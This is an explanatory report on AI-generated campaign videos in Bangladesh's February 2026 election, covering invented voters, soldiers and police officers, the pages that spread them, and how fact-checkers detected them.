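# AI-generated disinformation before Bangladesh's February 2026 parliamentary election

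## The February 2026 election and how AI video reached voters

In the weeks before Bangladesh's parliamentary election of 12 February 2026, people running partisan pages on Facebook, YouTube and TikTok posted hundreds of short videos made with artificial intelligence (AI). Many showed people who do not exist, such as shopkeepers, villagers and police officers, declaring which party they would vote for. Others showed real politicians saying things they had not said. In January 2026 Prothom Alo, one of the country's leading newspapers, fact-checked a group of these clips in *AI-generated videos spread disinformation online, authorities yet to act*. The newspaper traced them to AI tools and found no visible action by the Election Commission, the constitutional body that runs elections.

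Disinformation is false or misleading content spread to deceive, while misinformation is false content whatever the motive. Fact-checkers can often show that a video is false, but they can seldom show intent. Miraj Ahmed Chowdhury, who heads the research organisation Digitally Right, says in Prothom Alo's *Deepfake and cheapfake fears in elections, 10 tactics used more* that it is easy to find the accounts that spread a clip, but finding the people behind them takes investigations that fact-checkers cannot carry out.

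### The parties and the calendar

The election was the first since a mass uprising ended fifteen years of increasingly repressive rule by the Awami League, the party of Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina. The EU Election Observation Mission's *Bangladesh 2026 Final Report* (2026) traces the revolt to student protests against quotas for public-sector jobs. The police responded violently, the protests spread, and Hasina fell from power in August 2024. Muhammad Yunus, a Nobel Peace Prize laureate, then led an interim government of technocrats, civil society figures and student leaders.

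In May 2025 the interim government banned all Awami League activity under the Anti-Terrorism Act, and the Election Commission suspended the party's registration. As a result, the party, which had won the previous four elections, had no candidates in this one. In November Bangladesh's International Crimes Tribunal sentenced Hasina to death in absentia for crimes against humanity. Awami League supporters called for a boycott of the election, and by election day TikTok posts under the party's hashtags had drawn about 183 million views.

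The two remaining camps were led by the Bangladesh Nationalist Party (BNP) and its main rival, Bangladesh Jamaat-e-Islami (Jamaat). The BNP, which had boycotted the 2014 and 2024 elections, ran under Tarique Rahman, who had recently returned from 17 years in exile. Jamaat is the largest Islamist party. Its registration was suspended from 2013 to 2025, and opponents still criticise it for opposing independence in 1971. It led an eleven-party alliance that included the National Citizen Party (NCP), founded by leaders of the 2024 uprising. Chatham House's *Bangladesh election reveals a transformed political landscape* (2026) treats the pact as a strategic compromise between unlike partners. The pact followed the murder of Sharif Osman Hadi, a student leader and parliamentary candidate, and rested partly on a shared opposition to Indian influence. Some NCP founders resigned over it.

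Parties campaign under symbols. BNP's is the sheaf of paddy, Jamaat's is the scales and the Awami League's is the boat. Speakers in AI clips often name the symbol along with the party or instead of it.

The Election Commission announced the schedule on 11 December 2025, and official campaigning ran from 22 January to 10 February 2026. On 12 February, the country elected a new parliament and voted in a referendum on the July National Charter, a package of constitutional reforms. BNP won the parliamentary election. Much of the AI material that fact-checkers collected dates from the first half of January, before official campaigning began.

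### Who was watching

Almost half of Bangladeshis had internet access by the end of 2025, according to the EU Election Observation Mission. Close to 70 per cent of voters had access, and almost half of all voters were active on social media. More than 70 per cent of people in urban areas were online, compared with 36.5 per cent in rural areas. Facebook, YouTube and TikTok were the main platforms for news, although large parts of the population still relied on television. The observers put the number of Bangladeshi users of Meta, Facebook's owner, at more than 73 million.

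Digital skills are harder to estimate. The observers cite a December 2020 study by the BRAC Institute of Governance and Development, in which 82 per cent of the rural population had low or no digital skills. That figure is old and includes many people who never go online, so it probably overstates the inexperience of those who watch Facebook videos. The fact-checker Qadaruddin Shishir put digital literacy at around 10 per cent in Dhaka Tribune's *AI-generated videos stir political storm ahead of Bangladesh elections* (2025), but did not say how he arrived at that figure.

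Viewers' comments offer more direct evidence, but it is still weak. *Unlabeled AI-generated media floods election campaigns as platforms fail to enforce rules*, Abrar and Islam's audit of videos from 1 to 15 January 2026, found people thanking and blessing AI characters as if they were real. One viewer of a pro-BNP clip thanked its elderly speaker as "uncle". Some viewers clearly seem to have been fooled. But Chatham House describes widespread bot-generated comments during the campaign, and a friendly comment may come from a supporter who does not care whether the speaker exists.

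The videos also appeared in feeds where the source of news was often unclear. Some of the most successful accounts were pseudo-media pages, which are unofficial pages that look like news outlets but have no accountable newsroom. The EU Election Observation Mission found that their imitation news alerts were the most engaging content of the campaign. The second most engaging were "polls" that showed rival candidates side by side and asked users to vote with a like or a heart. Some of the reactions to these polls were artificial.

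### From a written prompt to a talking clip

A text-to-video model turns a written description, called a prompt, into video. Fact-checkers most often link the Bangladeshi clips to Google's Veo 3, which works by diffusion. CODE Magazine's *Veo 3 The Clockwork Hand* describes this method in two stages. In training, developers add random noise to existing material step by step, and the model learns to reverse the process. To make a new video, the model starts from noise and gradually removes it, guided by the prompt. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Sora 2 Team*, the developers of a rival model explain that diffusion produces the whole clip at once instead of frame by frame, which helps keep the picture from degrading as the clip goes on.

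AI video became practical for political use once it included sound. Google launched Veo 3 in May 2025 and announced in *Fuel your creativity with new generative media models and tools* that the model could generate audio, including dialogue between characters, which earlier versions could not. A user could now describe an old man in a village market, write his line, and receive a finished clip with his voice and the noise of the market behind him, without an actor, a camera or a separate voice recording. The clips were eight seconds long, according to Google (2025).

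An eight-second clip has room for a sentence or two of speech. A longer speech requires generating several clips and joining them, and the joins tend to show. In the two videos that open their audit, Abrar and Islam noticed that the scene changed about every eight seconds. This is a useful clue but proves little alone, because an editor can trim clips to uneven lengths and real footage can have regular cuts. By September 2025, Google was also promoting an outside editing tool that used Veo 3 to build coherent videos of up to 64 seconds.

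Prices fell quickly. Veo 3 was at first available to subscribers paying $249.99 a month. 9to5Google's *Google brings Veo 3 to all Gemini app ‘Pro’ subscribers worldwide* (2025) reported that Google extended it in July to the $19.99 plan, in 159 countries. A week later, *Turn your photos into videos in Gemini* (Sharon, 2025) reported that more than 40 million Veo 3 videos had been made in seven weeks and introduced a feature that animates a still photograph. In September, Google also cut prices for developers, who pay by the second. Eight seconds of video with sound from the faster version of the model fell from $3.20 to $1.20, based on prices in The Decoder (2025).

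Some Bangladeshis did not have to pay. The Daily Star's *How students can get Google Gemini Pro free in 2025* (2025) described a free year of Google's paid AI plan for university students who signed up by 9 December, and DigiBangla Tech's *Google Grants Gemini Pro* listed Veo 3 among the plan's features. The first wave of Bangladeshi campaign clips came in June 2025, before most of these price reductions, so low prices better explain the volume of clips in January 2026 than how the practice began.

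### Deepfakes, cheapfakes, invented voters and photocards

In this report, "deepfake" means AI-made or AI-altered video, image or audio that shows a real person doing or saying something they did not. News reports often use the word more broadly, for anything false made with AI. On the morning of 7 January 2024, the day of Bangladesh's previous parliamentary election, a deepfake video spread that falsely showed Abdullah Nahid Nigar, an independent candidate in the Gaibandha-1 constituency, withdrawing from the race. Prothom Alo reports that the video confused many voters, though nobody seems to have measured how many.

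People make cheapfakes with little or no AI by cutting a real recording, putting a false caption on it or presenting an old picture as new. Before the 2026 vote, Chatham House noted a surge of short clips of politicians' remarks on religion, taken out of context to provoke outrage.

In an invented-voter video, an AI-made character poses as an ordinary citizen, rather than a specific real person, and endorses or attacks a party. In one clip from 4 January 2026, which Abrar and Islam examined, an old man in a busy market says he will vote for the sheaf of paddy because BNP will give people like him family, farming and health cards, and he will no longer have to work as a day labourer. A real voter might well say this, but the clip falsely implies that one did.

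Rumman Chowdhury, an AI researcher who uses the word "softfake" for doctored media that flatter a candidate, reviewed similar clips for *GenAI Storms Bangladesh's Pre-Election Campaigns* (Toma, 2025). She judged them more dangerous than the deepfakes people usually imagine, "because we're often less on guard." This is her expert opinion, which she did not test on viewers.

A photocard is a news graphic with a headline, a photo and an outlet's logo. Newsrooms regularly publish them on Facebook, which makes them easy to imitate. Global Voices' *How artificial intelligence and synthetic reality shaped Bangladesh’s 2026 election* (2026) describes forgeries in the style of Somoy TV, Channel i and the newspapers Jugantor and Kaler Kantho, as well as false quotes attributed to the Jamaat candidate Syed Abdullah Muhammad Taher. Most such forgeries are cheapfakes, and they fool well-informed people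 too. Prothom Alo counted at least seven political leaders and other prominent figures who cited fake photocards on television talk shows.

### How fact-checkers identify AI video

Most of what is known about these videos comes from a few organisations. Dismislab, a verification and research group founded in Dhaka in 2022, published the audits by Toma and by Abrar and Islam. Rumor Scanner debunks individual claims and keeps running tallies of them. FactWatch is a private Bangladeshi fact-checking initiative. The French news agency AFP runs a fact-checking service covering Bangladesh, and Prothom Alo checks videos through its own desk. On election day alone, Rumor Scanner, FactWatch and a third group published some 70 fact-checks and analyses. These reached a small part of Facebook's audience, about four million users by the EU Election Observation Mission's count.

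The best evidence that a video is AI-generated is an admission from its maker. Clarion India's *Video of Bangladeshi Hindu Appealing for India’s Help is AI-generated* (2026) describes a case in which AFP obtained one. AFP's fact-checkers ran still frames from the clip through a reverse image search and found the same footage on a Facebook page, posted on 24 December 2025 among several similar videos. The page's owner told them that AI had produced the clips.

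Usually no one confesses to faking a video, so checkers look for faults in the picture. Daily Dhaka Times lists the signs that Dismislab uses: overly smooth skin, distorted hands, odd eye movements, lips out of step with the words, and nonsensical Bengali lettering in the background. The Daily Star adds unnatural blinking and mismatched lighting. But these signs are disappearing. *Is Bangladesh prepared for AI-generated info wars in upcoming elections?*, in The Business Standard, describes a clip of an invented police officer whose only visible fault was a brief fade-out in the middle, which a viewer scrolling on a phone would have had almost no chance of spotting.

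Hidden marks are more reliable, within limits. Google's *We're bringing Veo 3 to more countries* (2025) states that everything its generative models produce carries SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google's detector can read. Annie Lab (2025), a fact-checking project in Hong Kong, describes SynthID alongside C2PA, a standard for attaching a record of a file's origin and later changes to the file. Detecting SynthID is strong evidence that a Google tool made or edited the material, though it may not show which of the two happened. If the detector finds nothing, the video may still come from another company's model.

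The Kofi Annan Foundation's *The GenAI Factor at the Ballot Box* (2024), a review of earlier elections, noted that the largest platforms called it impossible to detect all AI-generated content. It concluded that nobody could say exactly how much such content was used. Any total for Bangladesh likewise includes only the content that someone found.

### What came before, in 2024 and 2025

AI played a small part in the January 2024 election. Toma describes only a handful of incidents, including fake candidate withdrawals like the one in Gaibandha-1 and fabricated speeches. Doctored images, misleading videos and false written claims were far more common.

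In mid-June 2025, a few weeks after the release of Veo 3, Jamaat supporters began posting street interviews in which AI-made fruit sellers, rickshaw pullers, professionals and Hindu women backed Jamaat. BNP supporters followed within days, and supporters of the NCP and the Awami League also made clips. Toma collected 70 different videos posted on Facebook between 18 and 28 June. Together they had more than 23 million views, an average of about 328,000 each. On 28 June, BSS's *Rumors being spread against political parties through AI made videos* (2025) carried a warning from FactWatch about political videos made with Veo 3 and text-to-speech tools.

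Toma gathered the clips from her own Facebook feeds, so they show what Facebook's software served to one researcher in Dhaka's fact-checking community. Popular clips were more likely to reach her, so her average view count is probably too high for AI campaign videos in general. Each play also counts as a view, so one person can account for several.

Das (2025) reviewed 1,013 separate pieces of misinformation from the second quarter of 2025 and found that video had overtaken still images for the first time as the main form of AI-generated misinformation.

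It is less clear who directed the June campaign. A watermark led Toma to a page called "Jamaat Shibir Supporters" (Shibir is Jamaat's student wing), whose operators confirmed that they used Veo 3 and said they were acting on their own. Accounts tied to senior Jamaat figures shared the clips, but Toma found no official party page that endorsed them. Supporters of one party also reposted videos made by another party's supporters whenever the target suited them, so the page a clip appears on does not reliably show who made it. Ahsanul Mahboob Zubair, the head of Jamaat's media department, told Dismislab that the videos were not part of an organised campaign and that he believed local media cells and supporters were behind them. He added that the party planned to make AI part of its official work.

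## Invented voters on Uttarbanga Television and similar pages

Prothom Alo opened its report of 19 January 2026 with a video of a middle-aged woman who is missing an arm. She says the leaders of a political party took money from her for a disability allowance card that they never delivered. She says she will no longer vote for that party and names the one she will vote for instead. A Facebook page called Uttarbanga Television had posted the video on 10 January. By the early evening of 18 January, it had nearly one million views, about 55,000 reactions, more than 1,200 comments and over 21,000 shares.

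The newspaper's fact-checkers concluded that the video was AI-generated. They did not name the parties, but Rabbi's *They look like voters. They're AI* (2026) identifies the accused as BNP leaders and reports that the woman also says they threatened her when she demanded a refund. AFP debunked what is probably the same clip or a copy of it. Its report, carried by Malay Mail (2026) on 9 February, describes an AI-generated woman who had lost an arm and appealed to people not to vote for BNP.

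No such complainant exists, but the woman on screen closely resembles Rikta, a garment worker who lost an arm when the Rana Plaza factory building collapsed in Savar, outside Dhaka, in April 2013, killing more than 1,100 people. The Dissent, a digital investigative outlet, went a little further than Prothom Alo and found that the maker appeared to have used Rikta's image to create the speaker, Rabbi reports. The Daily Star very probably interviewed the same woman in the week of the collapse, for *Rescued after 45 hrs under rubble*. The Rikta in that interview was a 25-year-old sewing operator who earned 4,700 taka a month. A sewing machine had pinned her right hand, and civilian rescuers cut off her arm with a hand saw to get her out.

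If The Dissent is right, the clip is close to being a deepfake as well as an invented-voter video. The maker could have animated a photograph of Rikta and written the complaint for her. Nobody names the woman in the published descriptions of the clip, and most viewers probably did not recognise her. Those who did would have seen a survivor of a national disaster accusing BNP leaders of cheating her.

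### How the page grew

Dismislab had investigated Uttarbanga Television shortly before Prothom Alo did. The name, also spelled Uttorbongo Television, means "North Bengal Television" and suggests a regional broadcaster, but according to Rabbi's account of the investigation, someone created the page on 30 October 2021 as "Human Help" and renamed it "Help Mission" the same day. It became "Hum Bolo" that December and took its present name on 7 July 2022. Jago News' *Humans who never lived now shape public opinion in Bangladesh's politics* reports that the page used to post charity appeals and motivational material. A Facebook page normally keeps its followers when its owner renames it, so some people who had followed a charity page may have ended up following a page named as a television channel.

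Facebook's transparency information listed seven administrators for the page, all in Bangladesh. This makes a foreign operation less likely, but it does not identify them or show whether anyone paid them. The page had more than 90,000 followers when Dismislab reported on it and 106,000 on the evening of 18 January. Dismislab's report discusses a clip from 10 January, so most of that growth probably happened within about a week.

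The page posted its first AI-generated political video on 15 December 2025, days after the Election Commission announced the schedule. In it, a grandmotherly character declared her support for Jamaat, and by the next morning four more "voters" of different ages and dialects had done the same. Rabbi dates an early clip of an elderly woman to 12 December but also gives 15 December as the start, which fits Jago News' account better. The old woman Rabbi describes says she will vote for Jamaat and not for the boat, the Awami League's symbol, although the party was barred and the boat would not be on the ballot.

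By mid-January Dismislab had counted 35 AI videos promoting Jamaat on the page, or roughly one a day. In most, a character speaks straight to the camera for a few seconds, as if stopped in the street by a reporter, and ends by backing the scales, Jamaat's election symbol. The most popular, a 28-second video of a fruit seller criticising BNP, had more than eight million views. If the maker used Veo 3, with its eight-second limit, the video must have combined at least four clips.

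Behind him, a three-wheeled taxi also changed into an impossible shape, a rickshaw puller's face blurred, and the Bengali on a signboard was meaningless. Besides noting these faults, Dismislab's researchers ran videos from the page through Google's SynthID detector, which found the company's watermark. They also used DeepFake-o-meter, an open tool from the University at Buffalo that combines several detection methods to estimate the probability that a file is synthetic.

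Eight million views is almost ninety times the page's follower count. Even if some people watched repeatedly, most viewers must not have followed the page and must have come through shares and Facebook's recommendations. A viewer who saw the fruit seller this way had little reason to look up the page's past names.

Bubun and Ayon (2026), in *Onslaught of AI content aims to sway voters*, measured engagement instead of views. Within a day of posting, 14 of the page's AI videos had drawn 1.06 million reactions, comments and shares, about 64 per cent of all the engagement in their sample of AI content from 19 pages, profiles and groups. That averages about 76,000 per video, but a few popular videos, such as the one with the fruit seller, probably account for much of the total. The page's full total was almost certainly higher, because Dismislab found more than twice as many videos over roughly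 the same weeks.

It is unclear how much of this engagement came from real people. Jago News reports that commenters on the one-armed woman's video blessed her and prayed for her. Bubun and Ayon thought many of the friendly comments on another pro-Jamaat clip came from bots, though they do not explain how they could tell. When they contacted Uttarbanga Television, its operators replied that all their reactions, comments and shares came from real individuals. The operators also denied any political ties and said they aimed to present the "truth" to society. The Daily Star (2026) printed the reply on 25 January, along with a similar one from another pro-Jamaat page, Haque Television. Next Insight Network, a pro-BNP page, did not answer several messages.

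The denial of party ties may be accurate in a narrow sense. Bubun and Ayon found no official party accounts among the pages they studied, and they assigned each page to a camp by reading its 30 most recent posts. This method shows which party a page favours, but not whether the party knows or pays the people who run it.

### The same method on both sides

Supporters of both main parties used invented voters. Extortion was the most common theme on the pro-Jamaat pages. In one clip that Abrar and Islam describe, a shopkeeper says that people who use BNP's name eat at his shop without paying and threaten to close it when he asks for money. He promises to vote for Jamaat. In similar clips by other makers, a peanut seller complains that members of every party except Jamaat take his peanuts without paying, and the owner of a flatbread shop says BNP leaders will shut him down unless he feeds them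 for free.

On 13 January, a fruit seller on Haque Television warned that BNP was planning to steal votes as the Awami League had done. Dawn's *Bangladesh election* (2026) reports that Uttarbanga Television posted a staged interview with an elephant handler who called BNP the "real extortionist". The line probably alludes to elephant handlers in Bangladesh who make shopkeepers pay before the animal will move on.

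The makers also argued over policy. BNP had promised a "family card", a welfare card for households, and pro-Jamaat clips attacked it as an "inducement" and a "trap of deception". In one, an invented Hindu woman tells the public to meet BNP's representatives with brooms if they come offering the card. In the pro-BNP clip of 4 January, the old labourer in the market gives the card as his reason for voting BNP. The one-armed woman's story may not have been written with the family card in mind, but anyone who believed that BNP leaders took bribes for disability cards would have had reason to distrust the party's promise of family cards.

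BNP's supporters made several videos in which AI-generated children ask for votes, some wearing clothes made with sheaves of paddy. One little girl recites that Tarique Rahman has said the country belongs to the common people. Another says she feels hope when she hears his name. Children cannot vote, so these clips give little indication of how anyone will vote. The children's role is closer to that of children in conventional advertising, although a viewer may still believe that a girl is real and that her parents support BNP.

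Attacks on Jamaat mostly concerned its religion and its opposition to independence in 1971. Abrar and Islam describe an AI character on a podcast set who says that Jamaat is loyal to Pakistan rather than Bangladesh. In another clip, a woman says she would be more afraid of one Jamaat supporter following her than of a pack of dogs. Next Insight Network posted a 16-second reel of a man dressed as an Islamic preacher accusing Jamaat of abandoning the Islam practised in Madinah, the city where Muhammad founded the first Muslim community. An attack on an Islamist party's piety is likely to sound more credible from a preacher than from a BNP activist.

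Some invented supporters were not meant to help the party they endorsed. Prothom Alo found clips of women in bikinis saying they will vote for an Islamist party, which the newspaper considered clearly damaging to that party's image. It also found a clip of a monkey asking for votes. BNP supporters had used swimwear in the same way in June 2025, when Toma found a character warning that a vote for Jamaat would leave the country "stripped bare".

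In Bubun and Ayon's sample, the two sides attacked each other about equally often, with 27 items against BNP and 26 against Jamaat, but pro-Jamaat pages had by far the larger audience. Jamaat's media chief, Ehsanul Mahbub Jubair, nevertheless told Prothom Alo that his party was "targeted the most" by AI attacks and disinformation. He said Jamaat had raised the matter several times with the Election Commission and was not satisfied with the response.

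### Who makes the clips, and what they earn

The best evidence of motive comes from an administrator of a page that produces AI campaign videos, who told Abrar and Islam that the people behind it wanted to see an Islamic party in power. The administrator claimed no direct financial motive but acknowledged that the pages bring in income. The same person ran two more of the 21 Facebook pages and profiles in the audit, although the three appeared to be separate supporters of the same cause.

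Abrar and Islam do not name the page or say how much it earned, and they could not check the stated motive. The political explanation is plausible and matches what the operators of "Jamaat Shibir Supporters" had told Toma, but political conviction and money are hard to separate here. A page that consistently posts for one party may be run by people who believe in it, or by people seeking money who have noticed that the party's supporters readily share such posts.

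Nobody can safely infer a page owner's politics from what the page posts, because the owner may be posting for money. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) interviewed a man in Pakistan who posts AI-generated anti-Muslim videos for British audiences, although he is a devout Muslim and runs other accounts that share verses from the Quran. He said that one of his Facebook pages alone earned him about $1,500 a month. That figure is a poor guide to what a Bangladeshi page makes, because advertisers generally pay more to reach viewers in Britain.

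Money could also explain some of the repetition. Once the fruit seller video had eight million views, anyone who wanted votes or advertising income had good reason to make another video of a street vendor complaining about BNP. The available evidence does not show which motive mattered more to the people running Uttarbanga Television.

### What is false when the complaint may be true

Some Bangladeshi shopkeeper has very likely had to feed party activists for free, and somebody has probably paid a bribe for a disability card. Detection tools cannot check such claims, and Rabbi notes that a watermark does not show whether what a video says is true. A person who shares the one-armed woman's clip could therefore accept that she is AI-generated and still insist that she is right about the BNP.

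She is still a false witness, and her apparent testimony makes the accusation more believable. Readers can allow for a Jamaat supporter's interest in writing that BNP leaders take bribes from disabled people, but a woman with one arm who says they took her money seems to speak from experience, with nothing to gain. If she were real, BNP could ask her who took the money and where, and a reporter could talk to her neighbours. Because she is invented, the party has no name, place or date with which to disprove the story, and can only issue a general denial.

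The clip also describes an event that never happened. The woman says that BNP leaders took money from her, but she does not exist. Even if bribery is common in the disability allowance system, her specific accusation is false. The shopkeeper's story about unpaid meals and threats has the same problem. Md. Ruhul Amin Mollick, the Election Commission's director of public relations, made a similar distinction when he told Abrar and Islam that criticism was acceptable as long as it did not involve false or fabricated claims.

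By this standard, the old labourer does much less harm. He accuses nobody and only repeats BNP's promises and says how he will vote. There would be little to object to if the maker had printed the same promises on a leaflet without him.

His clip does misrepresent public support. One labourer's view is almost no evidence of how an election will go, but someone who saw a grandmother, a fruit seller, a disabled woman and a migrant worker standing in a desert all back the scales within a few weeks might reasonably conclude that Jamaat was gaining ground among ordinary people. Raso, who analysed election misinformation for Dismislab, found that the people making it were increasingly attributing false statements to AI-generated "ordinary citizens". Other false claims covered by the analysis portrayed Jamaat as internationally recognised or close to victory.

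In one video that Abrar and Islam found, a supposed journalist asks seven people how they will vote. Five strongly favour Jamaat and two support BNP. Including the two BNP supporters makes the video look more like an honest survey. Even seven real interviews would be almost useless for judging a national electorate, and whoever wrote the video invented these answers.

The clips are not evidence for or against Jamaat's popularity, because their makers could have produced the same clips if the party had no voters. The impression of support they gave may still have been partly correct, since Jamaat came second in the election and its voters must have included real grandmothers and fruit sellers.

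### The defence that this is drama

A maker of these videos could argue that they are dramatised advocacy. Parties in many countries hire actors to play grateful pensioners and worried parents, and few people call those actors liars. On this view, the AI-generated old labourer does the same job for less money, so candidates who cannot afford a film crew can use him too. Miraj Ahmed Chowdhury of Digitally Right told Bubun and Ayon that he wanted to separate harmless political expression from content that crosses a "harm threshold" by inciting violence or undermining the election. He warned that blanket bans could disproportionately hurt candidates with less money.

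Tropa Majumdar, an academic who directs the advertising agency Expression Limited, had rejected this kind of defence when Toma asked her about the June 2025 clips. "These videos are pure fiction; the people don't even exist," she said. She accepts synthetic imagery in product marketing but thinks a political advertisement with invented people falsely implies real support.

Her objection is too broad, because it would also apply to a pensioner played by an actor, who does not exist either. Whether viewers can tell they are watching a performance matters more. A conventional party advertisement usually makes its sponsor obvious. Uttarbanga Television's characters appeared in what looked like street interviews, on a page with a broadcaster's name, and Abrar and Islam found that most of the AI videos in their Facebook sample had no AI label. The commenters who thanked and blessed the characters,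 at least those who were real people, do not seem to have thought they were watching a performance.

Majumdar conceded that such videos are harder to stop once their makers disclose the use of AI. A clear on-screen notice would solve most of the problem with the old labourer's clip, making it an ordinary advertisement for BNP's welfare promises. It would do less for the one-armed woman's clip, because viewers would know that she was a character but would still hear that BNP leaders take bribes for disability cards, a claim the maker would need evidence for. Using Rikta's face would also require her permission.

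Satire has a better claim to protection, since the joke usually depends on the audience knowing that the scene is made up. Viewers can easily tell that the monkey is made up, and most can probably tell that the women in bikinis are too, though a clip made as a joke can reach people who take it literally. But pages can also label content as satire when it is not. WITNESS's *Public Comment to OSB on the Role of Generative AI in Elections* (2026) describes a Hungarian TikTok page, "BiteGeg", which presented its content as parody and humorous sketches but posted videos that reinforced political narratives about forced conscription in Ukraine and the opposition's alleged policies.

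The operators of Uttarbanga Television avoided direct questions from Bubun and Ayon about whether their videos were authentic and whether they were misleading the public. They did not describe the videos as sketches or dramatisations.

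## Invented soldiers, police officers and Hindu voters

Unlike an invented fruit seller, an invented character in uniform seems to speak for the army or the police. In one clip that Prothom Alo found to be AI-generated, a man in Bangladesh Army uniform urges viewers to support a party. By 18 January 2026 it had more than a million views, over 89,000 reactions, about 2,500 comments and 26,000 shares. The one-armed woman's video had nearly as many views by then but far fewer reactions.

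The newspaper did not name the party, which was probably Jamaat. *Fake alliances, seat-sharing, and surveys shape election disinformation narratives* (Raso, 2026) lists an AI-made army officer asking for votes for Jamaat among the false claims that fact-checkers debunked between mid-December and mid-January. Bubun and Ayon describe an officer who says there is no alternative to Jamaat for a country free of terror and extortion. The three accounts may describe one clip or several.

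On 14 January the army said on its official Facebook page that groups with vested interests were spreading AI-generated content and misleading photocards to damage its image, and it asked the public not to be misled. The video was still online four days later, but Prothom Alo does not mention any request to remove it.

The motive the army described also fits the clip poorly. Dressing a character as a soldier to win votes works only if viewers respect soldiers, so the maker more likely wanted to use the army's good reputation than to damage it. Still, a viewer who believed the clip could well have concluded that the army was taking sides.

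The army issued another warning on 1 December 2026, almost ten months after the vote. *Bangladesh Army warns of AI-generated disinformation spreading across social media* (bdnews24.com, 2026) reports that the military's public relations wing said people were using AI to make false content against the army, and that it was trying to identify them. The reported statement does not mention the election or soldiers endorsing parties, so it is not evidence that clips like the January one were still circulating.

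The December statement advised people to look for inconsistencies in picture and sound, which would have helped little against the best campaign clips even in January. Its suggestion to follow the army's official pages was more useful, because if the army had really decided to back a party, the news would probably have appeared in more places than one short video.

### Why a uniform matters at election time

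Soldiers had a larger role in this election than in earlier ones. At a press conference on 5 February, covered by bdnews24.com in *Army raises alarm over social media misinformation as ‘key threat’ before polls* (2026), Brigadier General Dewan Mohammad Monzur Hossain said the army was deploying 100,000 personnel, compared with at most 42,000 in previous elections. Soldiers had previously waited at a distance as a reserve force, but this time they could go up to the premises of polling centres so that people could vote without fear.

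A voter who believed the clip would therefore have heard a party endorsement from one of the people about to guard the ballot. That might have encouraged a Jamaat supporter. Even if the clip persuaded no one to vote for Jamaat, it could have made a BNP supporter wonder whether soldiers would step in if Jamaat activists caused trouble at the polling centre, and given that voter a reason to distrust the result if Jamaat had won.

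Monzur Hossain called false and misleading information the "biggest threat" to the election. He said its purposes included making candidates look bad, keeping voters at home and casting doubt on the neutrality of the people and institutions running the vote. An invented officer who campaigns for a party can raise that doubt even if the maker only wanted votes.

### Police officers who predict the result

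The police also guard polling stations. Invented police officers appeared in more of the documented clips than invented soldiers did. A Facebook page called Akhi's Story posted six such videos in the month that Bubun and Ayon monitored. In some, officers condemn BNP's alleged crimes, and in others they celebrate a coming Jamaat victory. In two of the videos, officers equate support for Jamaat and its student wing with support for Islam.

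Akhi's Story probably had a much smaller audience than Uttarbanga Television. Bubun and Ayon do not give its engagement separately, but their figures imply that it and two other pro-Jamaat pages together drew about 14 per cent of the sample's engagement, from 29 items. Those items averaged roughly 8,000 reactions, comments and shares each in the first day, about a tenth of Uttarbanga Television's average.

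On 11 January a 30-second reel showed a police officer at a staged press conference. He predicted that Jamaat would win 200 of Bangladesh's 300 constituencies and used abusive language to accuse BNP of systematic extortion. Jamaat came second and fell far short of 200.

Tabassum examined an earlier clip of this kind in *Viral police officer's statement about election survey is AI-generated* (2025). In the 16-second video, from 7 December, an officer gives Jamaat 190 seats, BNP 40 and the NCP 20. "This is our survey," he says, and promises the rule of the Qur'an by February. Tabassum found no sign that the police had carried out any such survey. When she wrote, the copy in a Facebook group had 783 views and a copy on YouTube had 19,000.

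The clip had obvious faults. The officer's name badge carried Bengali letters that formed no word. The sign on the wall behind him first read "BANNNICH POLICE". At the eight-second mark, its lettering and logo changed and a second nameplate appeared in front of him. The timing suggests that the maker joined two eight-second clips and that the model generated the room again for the second one. Hive Moderation, a detection tool, put the likelihood of AI generation at 98 per cent.

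Viewers would treat a shopkeeper's election forecast as a guess, but they might suppose that the police have informants in every district and know things that newspapers do not. Abrar and Islam found two more clips in which officers make political judgements well outside police work. A woman in khaki uniform says that Jamaat is immensely popular and that foreign superpowers want it in power. A male officer says that he personally believes the country would be better off under Jamaat.

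Another maker used a police character to attack BNP without having him praise anyone else. Asia News Network's *Praise and smear around Bangladesh’s February elections spread online* describes a widely shared AI video in which an apparent officer says Tarique Rahman has promised greater privileges if BNP comes to power. The officer seems to be sharing good news, but a voter would take it to mean that BNP was buying police loyalty.

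All these officers are invented, which makes them harder to refute than a deepfake of a real one. In November 2025 a pro-Awami League page posted a fake video of Police Headquarters spokesman H M Shahadat Hossain saying that traffic had stopped and that citizens supported a lockdown. BSS's *BanglaFact identifies fake video using name of Police Headquarters* (2025) reports that the fact-checking team of the Press Institute Bangladesh exposed it. A real spokesman can deny making such a statement, but when the officer has no name and his badge is gibberish, the police can only say that they know of no such man, which is less convincing from a force with many thousands of officers.

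### Hindu characters who support Jamaat

Around 10 per cent of Bangladeshis are not Muslim, and most of these are Hindu. It is surprising for a Hindu to support Jamaat, the country's main Islamist party, and makers of pro-Jamaat clips used such characters from the start. One video that Toma collected in June 2025 shows a woman bringing her shopping home from the market. Vermilion in the parting of her hair marks her as a married Hindu. A street interviewer asks who she will vote for, and she says Jamaat. In another clip from that month, a man in a Mujib coat, a garment associated with the Awami League, says he has seen enough of the other parties and now supports Jamaat.

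By January, Uttarbanga Television had many of these characters, including elderly men in dhotis, women wearing conch bracelets and young people with local accents. Their most popular clip passed 1.6 million views, according to Jago News. In it, the man's eyebrows change shape and his fingers bend unnaturally.

Some of the characters claim to speak for all Hindus, though even a real Hindu voter could not know how millions of others would vote. "We Hindus will vote for Jamaat the most," says a woman in a clip that Abrar and Islam describe. She adds that Hindus would be safer under Jamaat and that the leaders of the "other party" are thugs, extortionists and criminals.

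These videos may have been aimed at least as much at Muslims as at Hindus, particularly Muslims who liked Jamaat's promises of honest government but worried about how an Islamist party would treat minorities. Such voters might find a Hindu's reassurance more convincing than Jamaat's own. Toma thought the June clips were meant to present Jamaat as a party that every part of society accepts. Bubun and Ayon quote a reply to a video in which a Hindu character promises Hindu votes for Jamaat. It reads "Alhamdulillah Bhalo", roughly "praise be to God, good". The writer was probably Muslim, which is consistent with the videos being aimed at Muslims, though this is only one comment.

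### When the endorsement sounds like a threat

Other invented Hindus talked about danger. Activate Rights, a non-profit, studied the online campaign from 11 December 2025 to 16 February 2026. IANS's *AI‑generated deception widely used to shape Bangladesh election outcomes* (2026), which relays The Daily Star's account of the study, describes AI-made minority characters who say that they are in danger or that people who do not vote for Jamaat will be sent to India. The article does not report how many clips there were or who posted them.

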